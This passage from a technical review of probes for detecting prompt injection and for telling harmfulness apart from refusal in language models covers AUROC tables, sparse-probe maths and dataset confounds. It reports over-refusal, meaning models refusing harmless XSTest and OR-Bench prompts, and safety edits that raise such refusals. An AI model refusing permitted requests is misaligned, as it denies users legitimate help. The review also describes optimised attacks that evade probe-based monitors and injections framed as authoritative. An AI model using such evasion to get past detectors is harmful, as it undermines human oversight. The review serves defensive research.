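| Warning to ignore embedded instructions | 500 | 0.0% | None succeeded |

Attention Tracker and the existence probe alone both rejected all the attacks that the model resisted, so the breach probe prevented most of the unnecessary refusals. But with the last two versions, the model resisted every attack, so having no defence would have worked just as well.

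Qin and colleagues emphasise that at most 3.8% of all attacks both succeeded and went undetected. The system missed a higher share of the attacks that succeeded. With tags around the data, it missed 9 of 43, or 21%.

Averaged over all six models and four tasks, the system rejected 18.4% of resisted attacks and caught 93.2% of successful ones. Translation was the hardest task. With Qwen3-32B, the system rejected between 22% and 38% of resisted translation attacks, depending on the instruction. Even with the most protected version, it missed about 50 of the 190 successful attacks.

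The breach probe's AUROC among attacks averaged 0.953. Using the existence probe's score to predict obedience gave only 0.707, so a confident detection is fairly weak evidence of whether the model will obey. But a single probe trained to distinguish successful attacks from all other prompts, including clean ones, reached 0.949, so training on whether the attack succeeded evidently mattered much more than having two probes.

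Qin and colleagues also average the breach probe's estimates to score how well an instruction resists attack. Across 144 combinations of model, task and instruction, ranking by this score almost exactly reversed the ranking by attack success (a rank correlation of −0.99). The score is of limited use, because a developer has to run the model on attacks to train the probe and could simply count the successes.

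The strongest test used attacks that an optimiser had tailored to the probes. Qin and colleagues gave two attack methods access to the probes' scores and used each method to try to evade each probe in turn, with 50 attacks per condition. When the gradient-based method targeted the breach probe, the model obeyed in 45 of 50 cases, and the defence missed 12 of those. In the other three conditions, the model obeyed in 49 or 50 cases, and the defence caught all of them. The test covered only Qwen3-8B, one task and one version of the instruction.

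### Ten heads for detection, hundreds for obedience

On Qwen3-8B, the existence probe selected about 10 heads per task, close to the 12 and 19 that Gupta and Tembey obtained with Attention Tracker's rule on other models. Most of the existence probe's heads had negative weights, so a lower ratio counted as evidence of an injection. The breach probe typically selected 100 to 300 heads, with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative weights. For Mistral-Nemo on summarisation, the existence probe's 7 heads were mostly in early layers, while the breach probe used mainly heads in middle and late layers.

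Qin and colleagues report that the two probes' weight vectors are nearly orthogonal. They conclude that the probes rely on largely different heads, and that detecting an injection and obeying it are distinct phenomena inside the model.

The head counts depend partly on the training settings, not just on the model. The existence probe's penalty was 60 times stronger than the breach probe's, and it had about twice as many training examples, so the penalty per example was about 30 times stronger. The penalties differed because the probes responded differently to stronger ones. As the researchers strengthened the existence probe's penalty, its AUROC stayed at 1.000 over a wide range while the number of heads fell sharply, whereas the breach probe gradually lost accuracy. This still supports the view that predicting obedience takes more heads.

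Near-orthogonality is weaker evidence. Qin and colleagues give no figure for the angle, and two vectors with such different numbers of non-zero weights are bound to be far from parallel. Suppose the existence probe gives equal weights to 10 heads and the breach probe gives equal weights to 200. Even if all 10 were among the 200, with the same signs, the cosine similarity would be

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.22$$

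where 1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal. A direct count of shared heads would be more informative.

The choice of attention measurement made little difference. On reading comprehension with Qwen3-8B, Qin and colleagues replaced the ratio with the share of attention on the instruction, the share on the data, both shares, their difference, or the logarithm of one divided by the other. The existence probe's AUROC was 1.000 every time, and the breach probe's stayed between 0.947 and 0.953. The ratio is insensitive to attention sinks, but this gave no measurable advantage here, perhaps because a probe over many heads can correct for sinks.

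### An unselected head may carry the same signal

Qin and colleagues interpret a non-zero weight as a sign that the head adds enough predictive evidence beyond what the other heads provide, given the chosen penalty. A head can therefore have a weight of zero because its measurements contain no information about the label or because another head supplies the same information.

Suppose two heads, A and B, have identical ratios on every prompt, and the probe needs a total weight of 0.2 on the pair. Weights of 0.2 and 0 give the same predictions and the same absolute-value penalty as weights of 0.1 and 0.1. With that penalty alone, the software may return either solution, and the first drops B altogether. Adding the squared part favors the equal weights, because 0.2² + 0² is 0.04 while 0.1² + 0.1² is 0.02. Zou and Hastie prove that exact copies then receive equal weights.

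But this protection is weak when the squared part of the penalty is small, and real heads are rarely exact copies. Suppose B's ratio has a correlation of 0.97 with A's, and the rest of its variation is noise unrelated to the label. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and a weight of 0.2 on A, training settles where extra weight on A would lower the loss at a rate of $\lambda(0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2) = 0.92\lambda$. Extra weight on B would lower the loss at 0.97 times that rate, or about $0.892\lambda$. B's weight stays at zero unless its rate exceeds $0.9\lambda$, so the probe keeps A and drops B.

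B would still detect attacks almost as well by itself. (A weight of 0.2 is realistic, since Qin and colleagues report −0.194 for one of the existence probe's heads.)

When two heads are similar, chance differences between training samples can determine which one a sparse probe keeps. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) calls selection by the absolute-value penalty highly unstable for this reason. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* warns of the same problem in mapping brain injuries, where some methods arbitrarily keep only one of two neighbouring spots even though damage to each predicts a symptom equally well. To measure this instability, a researcher could retrain the probe on resampled prompts and record how often it keeps each head.

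### A selected head may not respond to the attack

Conversely, *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear model can give a large weight to an input that has no relation to the label when that input helps cancel irrelevant variation in another input. Such an input is called a suppressor.

Suppose head C's ratio falls when an injection is present or when the document is long, while head D's ratio depends only on length.

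| Prompt | Head C | Head D | C minus D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, short document | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Clean, long document | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Attack, short document | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Attack, long document | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

No cut-off on C's ratio alone separates the two classes, because the ratio is lower for a long clean document than for a short one with an attack. Subtracting D's ratio from C's separates them perfectly, so the probe gives C a negative weight and D a positive one, even though D's ratio is the same with or without an attack.

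Qin and colleagues would classify D as an "anchoring" head, meaning one that shifts towards the instruction when an injection appears. They similarly interpret a positive weight in the breach probe as a sign that the head attends more to the instruction when the attack succeeds. Some of those heads may do this, but others may only correct for document length or something else. Comparing each selected head's average ratio in the two classes would help distinguish them. The paper plots this comparison for one head per probe, and the ratio moves in the direction that the weight implies. But the researchers picked those heads using a score that is positive only when the ratio moves in that direction.

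### Giving every head a weight

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, instead keep all the heads. They start from several objections to Attention Tracker. Its selection rule counts only heads that shift away from the instruction during an attack, so it discards heads that reliably shift towards the instruction. It gives the selected heads equal weight, however well each one separates normal prompts from attacks. It also needs labelled normal and attack prompts to choose its heads, although Hung and colleagues call it training-free.

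Kawasaki and Lee's replacement, AttnDA, uses the same means and standard deviations but turns them into weights. They measure the instruction-to-data ratio, which they found in Attention Tracker's published code in place of the simple share described in the paper. With the symbols from Attention Tracker's rule now referring to the ratio, and a small stabilising term left out, a head's weight is

$$w_c = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_N}{\sigma_N^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

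The detector multiplies each head's ratio by its weight, adds up the results, and flags an attack if the total is high. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classifier from 1936, simplified to ignore correlations between heads.

AttnDA would give a weight of about −192 to the invented head that passed Attention Tracker's rule and −70 to the one that failed, so the rejected head would still contribute. It would give +20 to a head whose attention rose from 0.30 to 0.40 with standard deviations of 0.05, whereas Attention Tracker would always discard that head.

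Since each weight depends only on its own head's statistics, identical heads get identical weights, and a head like D gets a weight of zero. This makes individual weights easier to interpret than those of a sparse probe. But the method doesn't produce a short list of heads unless the researcher adds a cut-off.

Kawasaki and Lee fixed an error in the published code that could shift the boundaries between instruction and data by one token, then tested both detectors on five models with up to 9 billion parameters. Three of the four datasets involve agents or assistants. AgentDojo hides injections in the results of an agent's tool calls, InjecAgent tests agents with a range of tools, and LLMail-Inject contains attacks on a simulated email assistant. The table shows average AUROC for Attention Tracker, then AttnDA.

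| Test dataset | Trained on Attention Tracker's artificial sentences | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other three datasets, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 / 0.62 | 0.62 / 0.94 | 0.57 / 0.64 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.76 / 0.83 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 / 0.84 | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.81 |

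(The last column averages the published results for each test dataset.)

The heads that Attention Tracker chose from artificial sentences were nearly useless on AgentDojo, which undermines Hung and colleagues' claim that one set of heads works across datasets. AttnDA did much better there when trained on AgentDojo examples. Under the same conditions, it was no better than Attention Tracker on the other three datasets, so the evidence for replacing Attention Tracker comes largely from AgentDojo and from transfer between datasets. The AgentDojo set had only 51 examples, split between training and testing. Resampling the test examples gave a 95% interval of 0.84 to 1.00 for AttnDA's average, still well above Attention Tracker's 0.62. That interval doesn't include the uncertainty from training on so few examples.

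Attention measurements transferred better across datasets than hidden states did. A logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state at the final token scored between 0.87 and 0.99 on the dataset it was trained on, but averaged 0.58 on the others, compared with 0.79 for AttnDA.

Kawasaki and Lee also tried a version of AttnDA that uses correlations between heads, as the BASIS probes can. They trained it on AgentDojo with Qwen2-1.5B. Its AUROC was slightly higher than the standard version's on AgentDojo (0.917 against 0.883), but much lower on LLMail-Inject (0.513 against 0.858) and InjecAgent (0.411 against 0.836). The paper says the standard version did better on all three other datasets, but on deepset it reports 0.811 for the standard version and 0.940 for the one that uses correlations. With so few training examples, this is limited evidence that combinations of heads transfer less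 well than individual heads.

The learned weights may explain why AgentDojo is different. For Qwen2-1.5B, weights learned on two resamples of the AgentDojo training data had an average cosine similarity of 0.80, while the average between AgentDojo and any other dataset was at most 0.17. About 42% of heads attended relatively more to the instruction during AgentDojo attacks, and Attention Tracker's rule excludes all of them. However, about a quarter of the heads changed sign when Kawasaki and Lee resampled the AgentDojo data, so they decline to interpret individual heads.

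## Whether the selected heads track the threat or the model's response

The two BASIS probes used the same attention measurements, but the one trained to detect injections selected far fewer heads than the one trained to predict whether the attack would succeed. Studies of harmful requests can similarly train a probe to predict either whether a prompt is harmful or whether the model will refuse it. In their data these two labels often match almost completely, because chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful prompts and answer nearly all ordinary ones.

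### Four kinds of prompt

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Direct requests from AdvBench | SORRY-Bench requests that the model accepts; successful jailbreaks |
| **Harmless request** | Questions with alarming wording from XSTest, a test of over-refusal | Ordinary instructions from Alpaca |

In a dataset of AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, models refuse nearly all the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. The three chat models that Zhao and colleagues studied refused between 96% and 100% of AdvBench requests. Suppose a model refuses 96% of the harmful half of a balanced dataset and answers every harmless prompt. A probe on a head whose output shows only whether the model will refuse could then correctly classify 98% of prompts as harmful or harmless. Wei and colleagues' probes could therefore have been detecting either harmfulness or refusal.

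Adding harmful requests that the model answers can distinguish a head that tracks harm from one that tracks refusal. But only harmless requests that the model refuses can distinguish a head that tracks refusal in general from one that responds only when the model refuses something harmful. A dataset therefore needs all four combinations: harmful and harmless requests, each both refused and answered.

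The two extra cells are harder to fill because a prompt's cell depends on how the model replies, so the researcher has to collect replies before assigning labels. The prompts in those cells are also unusual. XSTest questions provoke refusals partly because they contain words such as "kill", so a head that responds to such words could be mistaken for a refusal head.

Another option is to make the comparison within one row of the table. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) paired harmful prompts with either refusals or harmful answers, then looked for the heads that contributed most to refusal. The prompts are harmful in both cases, so their harmfulness cannot explain the difference, though the wording of the supplied replies might. Many of these heads were also among those the paper had linked to hallucination with the same kind of contrast. Patching out the overlapping heads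 raised the harmful-response rate, so a head can matter for refusal without being specific to safety.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao and colleagues used all four cells. They first averaged the residual-stream vectors for refused harmful prompts and for answered harmless ones, the two easy cells. They then scored each new vector $h$ by which average it resembled more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

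Only the harmful prompts that the model answered and the harmless prompts that it refused can show whether this score measures harm or refusal, because harm and refusal coincide in the other two cells. At the last token of the instruction, the average score was positive for these harmful prompts and negative for the harmless ones, so it followed harm. At the last token of the chat template, both signs were reversed and the score followed refusal. The choice of position might also affect which heads rank highest, although Zhao and colleagues did not divide the residual stream into heads.

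They also tested the two signals causally, using a harmfulness direction computed at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction computed at the end of the template. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless instructions. In Llama-3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction.

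To separate the effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether an instruction could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. A harmless instruction should get "No", the word that resembles a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is better evidence than the low cosine similarity between the two directions, which might be due only to their coming from different token positions.

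The harmfulness signal was less reliable when Zhao and colleagues used it as a detector. The table shows how often it correctly classified prompts from the two harder cells.

| Model | Harmless prompts that the model refused | Harmful prompts that the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 91.6% | 54.6% |

The Llama-2 results fit the view that a model can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. For the other two models, the detector classified more than 40% of the answered harmful requests as harmless. Those models may have answered partly because they did not represent those requests as harmful.

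Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful instructions. The models began to accept new harmful instructions, but the harmfulness score hardly changed. This fits the view that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. However, the researchers report similar results for the refusal representation, which should have fallen when the refusals stopped if it tracked the model's response.

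### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A model may also refuse a harmless request because it cannot know the answer, which gives another way to fill the cell for harmless requests that the model refuses. Son and colleagues' matched sets include these knowledge-based refusals alongside safety refusals, each with its own control. One prompt might ask for a fictional character's phone number, and another for the number of a resident in the user's apartment building. The model refuses the first because the number doesn't exist and the second to protect the resident's privacy.

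Son and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream at the last prompt token. Across six models, probes trained to distinguish safety refusals from their controls did so with 82% to 86% accuracy. Without retraining, the same probes distinguished knowledge refusals from their controls with 81% to 86% accuracy. The probes were trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones but worked about as well when neither side was harmful, so they were probably detecting something closer to refusal than to harm.

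Transfer was much weaker in the other direction. Probes trained on knowledge refusals were about 95% accurate on knowledge refusals but only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. The probes may have learned to recognise fictional or unverifiable names, which were enough to separate their training data.

The refusal directions for the two types had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. The paper also splits each direction into a shared part of length 0.92 to 0.95 and a type-specific part of length 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths add no independent evidence because the cosine similarity determines them. For two unit-length directions with cosine similarity $c$, the shared part has length $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, which is 0.947 when $c$ is 0.794.

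To study the heads, Son and colleagues used three models they had fine-tuned to refuse for both reasons. They measured how much each head wrote along a refusal direction and scored the head by the signed difference between refused prompts and controls. Most heads scored near zero for both types of refusal. Heads with stronger scores tended to contribute to both, while smaller groups contributed mainly to one.

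The researchers then removed the ten heads that wrote most along the part specific to knowledge refusals, which reduced the model's projection on that part more than removing random heads did. On safety prompts, however, removing these heads increased Gemma's projection. Removing the top five shared heads reduced the shared projection in all three models, and copying their outputs into control prompts increased it.

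These tests measured projections, which were also used to select the heads, rather than refusals. Adding the directions to the residual stream made models refuse more control prompts, but that tests the directions rather than the heads. There are also still no data on harmful requests that the model answers.

### Detection heads and refusal heads

In *How to Make LLMs Safer?* (2025), Chu, Sun and Weng distinguish detection heads, which are highly sensitive to harmful prompts, from refusal heads, which contribute to rejecting them. Their follow-up, *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), describes how to find each kind using 51 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a key word makes the request harmful.

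A detection head attends more to the word that differs when that word is harmful. If $T$ is the set of positions where the two prompts differ, the score for one pair is

$$D_c = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\Big(A^{(c)}_{\text{last},\,t}(x_{\text{harmful}}) - A^{(c)}_{\text{last},\,t}(x_{\text{neutral}})\Big)$$

The method averages this score over all the pairs. The invented head from the first section gives "steal" 0.665 of its attention and "wash" 0.212, so its score would be 0.453.

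To find refusal heads, Chu and colleagues average the residual stream over each of the model's replies. They subtract the average for neutral prompts from the average for harmful ones to get a refusal direction for each layer. They then average each head's output while the model replies to the harmful prompts, and score the head by projecting that average onto its layer's refusal direction. Like Huang and colleagues' score, this one leaves out the head's outputs on neutral prompts, but it keeps the sign of the projection.

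The harmful prompts usually lead to refusals and the neutral ones to answers, so both searches mostly compare refused harmful prompts with answered neutral ones. The lists of heads differ because one method measures attention within the prompt and the other measures head outputs during the reply. These comparisons cannot show that the heads found by the first method respond to harm and those found by the second respond to refusal.

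In a further test that offers some evidence, Chu and colleagues measured how much each group of heads wrote along the refusal direction at the last prompt token. They used harmful prompts, alarming but harmless prompts from the benchmark OR-Bench, plain harmless prompts, and difficult maths and knowledge questions. Each cell gives the result for detection heads first and refusal heads second.

| Prompts | Llama-2 | Guanaco | Qwen3 |
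|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.065 / 0.235 | 0.112 / 0.425 | 0.276 / 0.976 |
| Alarming but harmless | 0.017 / 0.145 | 0.038 / 0.173 | 0.082 / 0.356 |
| Plain harmless | 0.020 / 0.148 | 0.027 / 0.140 | 0.049 / 0.259 |

Both groups of heads wrote most for harmful prompts. They wrote less for difficult questions than for plain harmless prompts, so they do not simply respond to difficulty.

But the refusal heads in Llama-2 seem to track harm rather than refusal at this position. In a separate test, the unedited model refused 69.4% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. If its refusal heads tracked refusal, they should write much more for those prompts than for plain harmless ones, yet the values are 0.145 and 0.148. However, the two tests may have used different OR-Bench prompts, and the refusal signal might appear only once the reply begins, which is when Chu and colleagues selected these heads.

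To check whether the detection heads feed the refusal heads, they copied the detection heads' outputs from the neutral prompt into the run on the harmful one. In five of six models, this closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap between the two prompts in what the refusal heads wrote. Copying in the opposite direction closed 39.4% to 70.6%. Only the detection heads' outputs changed, so a shared earlier cause cannot explain the effect. In Llama-3, the figures were 0.7% and 18.2%, so most of the signal there probably reaches the refusal heads by another route.

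Chu and colleagues also edited the models by doubling the output projections of the top 3% of heads in each group. The table shows the share of replies that a judge model rated safe when AdvBench requests included an optimised suffix.

| Model | Unedited | Detection heads doubled | Refusal heads doubled | Both doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 72% | 97% | 92% | 99% |
| Llama-2 | 55% | 68% | 75% | 87% |
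| Mistral | 40% | 79% | 65% | 86% |
| Guanaco | 6% | 8% | 18% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 | 27% | 52% | 46% | 56% |
| Qwen3 | 53% | 91% | 88% | 93% |

Doubling both groups worked better than doubling either alone. The final version used the best combination for each model, which sometimes included strengthened neurons in the feed-forward networks. The edited models gave safe replies an average of 71% of the time against new suffixes optimised to defeat them, compared with 43% for the original models. Accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by about two percentage points on average.

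The edits also raised refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts by 6.5 to 16.7 percentage points in five of the six models, and lowered them by 5.2 points in the sixth, Llama-2. Llama-2's result fits Chu and colleagues' suggestion that scaling sharpens the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, but in the other five models the edits seem to have made refusal more likely in general. A safer reply to an attack therefore doesn't show that the strengthened heads recognise harm.

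Papers use "refusal head" and similar names for different sets of heads. Chu and colleagues place their refusal heads late in the network. *When Thinking Backfires* uses almost the same name for heads that attend to an empty thinking span, and finds the most influential ones in the lower layers. There may also be more than a few refusal heads. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the top ten heads accounted for only 45% of its measure of refusal-specific writing, and that reaching 80% took 67 heads.

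### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

Prompt injection has three cells instead of four, because an attack cannot succeed on a prompt that contains none. The cells are clean prompts, attacks that the model resists, and attacks that it follows. The labels "contains an injection" and "the attack will succeed" differ only for attacks that the model resists.

Gupta and Tembey compared five internal signals on this basis in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same template. A language model judged each reply twice, and a further pass settled disagreements and uncertain cases. An attack counted as successful only if the reply materially followed the planted instruction. By this standard, 800 attacks succeeded against Qwen and 569 against Gemma.

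One of the five signals came from Attention Tracker. PIShield is a linear probe on the residual stream at the last prompt token, trained to distinguish injected prompts from clean ones. Dong and colleagues trained an exposure probe that reads the residual stream just before the reply, using AgentDojo data labeled by whether the agent's latest tool result contained an injection.

The other two signals concern how the model represents the text. Role Confusion uses probes that recognise whether text belongs to a system message, a user or a tool, and here measured how much the untrusted text resembled a system message. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates internal states into words that the model could later use. Gupta and Tembey trained a classifier on how prominently words such as "injection" and "fraud" appeared in the J-lens output.

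The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing successful attacks from harmless prompts, then for distinguishing failed attacks from the same harmless prompts.

| Signal | Qwen: successful / failed | Gemma: successful / failed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 / 0.691 | 0.887 / 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 / 0.812 | 0.855 / 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 / 0.631 | 0.802 / 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 / 0.850 | 0.519 / 0.788 |
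| PIShield | 0.637 / 0.898 | 0.821 / 0.980 |

Attention Tracker and PIShield have almost the same overall AUROC on Qwen (0.794 and 0.793), but they are good at detecting different attacks. On Gemma, J-lens was barely better than chance at separating successful attacks from harmless prompts.

Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and J-lens capture a model's recognition of an attack, while the other three come closer to capturing the attack's influence on the reply. A model may easily recognise an explicit injection and easily reject it. But to follow a planted instruction, the model has to use information from the untrusted text, and Attention Tracker measures attention to that text at the last prompt token.

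The training label doesn't fully account for the split, since none of the five signals used labels for whether an attack succeeded. Attention Tracker selects its heads by comparing normal prompts with injected ones, and the exposure probe's labels also mark the presence of an injection, yet both did better on successful attacks. PIShield and the exposure probe are the same kind of classifier, applied to the residual stream at the end of the prompt. They differ in training data and layer, so those choices may matter as much as the label.

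Differences between the attacks could also explain part of the pattern. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that successful and failed attacks may differ in wording, length and source. To strengthen the set, they also replaced some failed attacks with successful variants, which had added text that presented the planted instruction as authoritative. These replacements make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma and 7% of those on Qwen. Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was almost the same for both models, 0.251 and 0.259, so the added text probably isn't the main cause.

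The comparison also used adapted versions of the methods. The exposure probe was trained on multi-step agent runs but scored single prompts. The use of Role Confusion to measure resemblance to a system message was exploratory. J-lens used the first 20 tokens of the reply as well as the prompt, so this version could not block an attack before the model began to answer.

Dong and colleagues compared the two labels directly on Qwen3-8B, in results that Gupta and Tembey cite. Probes trained on exposure reached AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976, compared with 0.825 to 0.891 for probes trained on attack success. Dong and colleagues also examined 634 turns in which the exposure probe correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. A head selected for registering injections could respond strongly in all of those turns.

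## How a probe can score well for the wrong reason

Even when the labels separate harm from refusal, a probe can score well on a head that matters for neither. The score may come from luck, prompt features that happen to correlate with the label, patterns the probe memorised, or a signal the head only copies. A probe may also find a direction that tracks the label but that the model doesn't use.

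### The luckiest of 1,024 probes

Suppose no head carries any information about the label, so each of 1,024 probes guesses at random on 50 validation prompts. One probe has only a 0.13% chance of getting 36 or more right. The chance that at least one of the 1,024 does so is

$$1-(1-0.0013)^{1024}\approx 0.74$$

Repeating this for every possible score gives the expected score of the best probe. If $X$ is the number of prompts that one probe gets right out of $n$, and $K$ probes guess independently, then

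$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}]=\sum_{m=1}^{n}\Big[1-P(X<m)^K\Big]$$

With 50 prompts and 1,024 probes this comes to 36.3 correct answers, an accuracy of about 0.73. A simpler formula works for larger validation sets. A guessing probe's accuracy averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, and the best of 1,024 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.25 standard deviations above the average:

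$$\text{expected best accuracy}\approx 0.5+3.25\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For 1,000 prompts, this gives 0.55.

Real heads are not independent. They read from the same residual stream, and researchers test their probes on the same prompts, so many of the probes make the same mistakes. If 1,024 heads behaved like 100 independent ones, the best score would average about 0.68 on 50 prompts instead of 0.73.

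Luck cannot explain the high scores that Wei and colleagues found. The worst head in Llama-2 scored 78% on their 240 validation prompts, while the top score among 1,024 probes guessing at random would average about 60%. But the ranking of the heads can still depend on luck. If 512 independent heads all had a true accuracy of 95%, the top score among them would average almost 99% on those prompts.

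The remedy is to test the chosen probe on a third set of prompts that wasn't used to train the probes or choose among them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for example, trains each type of probe from 100 random starting points, picks the best of each type by its loss on validation data, and compares the winners on test data. A fresh test set corrects the winner's inflated score, but the choice of head is just as arbitrary when hundreds are equally good.

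Researchers also choose the metric, the token position and the cut-off, and each choice gives them another chance to find something by luck. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) shows how to account for this. A removal test on Gemma 4 31B had picked out four heads, all ranked in the top 38 of 192 on a measure of text copying. The probability that four random heads would all rank that high is 0.0013. *Borrowed Geometry* then shuffled the scores among the heads 10,000 times, each time allowing the best of three measures and three cut-offs. The probability rose to 0.0133, which is about ten times as high but still small. However, the calculation leaves out a fifth head from the removal tests, which ranked only 114th.

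### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

A fresh test set doesn't help if it has the same flaws as the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts, about 105,000 examples, and trained logistic probes on the residual stream. Fomin compared standard cross-validation, where the test examples come from datasets also used for training, with training on all the datasets but one and testing on the one left out. The table shows the AUROC under each procedure.

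| Model | Datasets seen in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The probes did much worse on some datasets than these averages. When Fomin left out HarmBench, the Llama probe flagged only 43% of its harmful requests. When he left out InjecAgent, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks, but the probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none.

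Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can label these prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. A classifier trained on the same Llama activations identified a prompt's dataset with 89% accuracy. The gap was also 12.5 percentage points across five datasets that mix both kinds of prompt, so one-sided datasets are only part of the problem.

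Removing information about the source dataset did not fix this. Fomin erased the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset, which lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points overall, compared with 0.02 points for random directions. Accuracy fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent and rose by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject. The directions that predict the dataset evidently overlap with those that predict an attack.

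Fomin also measured how much each input to a probe depends on a particular dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight on input $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is the weight after leaving out dataset $i$, then the input's retention is

$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention near 1 means that no omission shrinks the weight much, and a negative retention means that the weight changes sign. The probe's inputs were features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a longer list of mostly inactive features. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in Llama, 14 had a retention of 0.5 or less. Deleting those 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated, so Fomin does not claim that the 14 cause the gap.

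The same ratio would also work for a probe that assigns weights to heads, as the BASIS probes do. If a head's weight shrinks from −0.20 to −0.02 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.1, so its selection depends mostly on that dataset.

### Prompts that only sound harmful

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer of seven chat models, using only one harmful dataset and the instruction dataset Alpaca for each probe. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the same two sources, but often failed completely on new datasets. A probe trained on Llama-3.1-70B with ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful dataset flagged 0.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 5.4% of harmless prompts from Dolly, another instruction dataset. Since the probe flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones, a badly placed threshold cannot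 be the only problem.

Training on more sources probably helps. Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on all the other datasets, caught 91% of AdvBench requests, while Wang and colleagues' two probes on the same model caught 15% and 42%. The studies differed in other ways, including the type of classifier.

To find out what their probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained a simple classifier on counts of words and short phrases. It usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the original datasets, so classifying them hardly requires a language model's internal states. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Finally, GPT-4o paraphrased these harmless versions. The table gives the results for probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

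| Model | Accuracy on original prompts | Harmless versions correctly called harmless | The same after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes had learned how AdvBench requests are phrased. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions, which contain alarming words.

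Wang and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that shallow pattern-matching is inherent in probing. Their training data never paired harmful and harmless requests with the same phrasing, so training didn't discourage the probes from relying on phrasing. When asked directly whether prompts were safe, the three models in the table classified between 96.5% and 100% correctly. A probe trained on closely matched pairs might find where the models make that distinction.

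A classifier trained on word counts gives a baseline for ranking heads. If it reaches 97% accuracy on the same prompts, 97% probe accuracy for a head is evidence only that the head has access to the words.

### Length and layout in injection probes

Attack prompts are usually longer than clean ones because the attacker adds text. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, examined this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, as it replayed recorded web-browsing tasks. They placed each injection in a banner on the screenshot, the text description of the page, or the output of a tool. A probe on the model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.998 for banners, 0.705 for page text and 0.771 for tool output.

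Each probe was compared with a classifier that used only four numbers: the current step, the number of steps in the task, the prompt's length, and the difference in length from the clean version of the same step. This classifier scored 1.000 on both kinds of text injection. The length difference alone is enough to separate the two classes, since it is zero for every clean step and positive for every attack. A real detector would not have the clean version for comparison, but the result shows that an evaluation on these pairs cannot distinguish a detector of malicious instructions from a detector of added text.

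Harmless insertions of similar length provide a better comparison. Li, Fan and Zhuang found that the probes scored the harmless text higher than the malicious text in 70% of tasks for page text and 85% for tool output.

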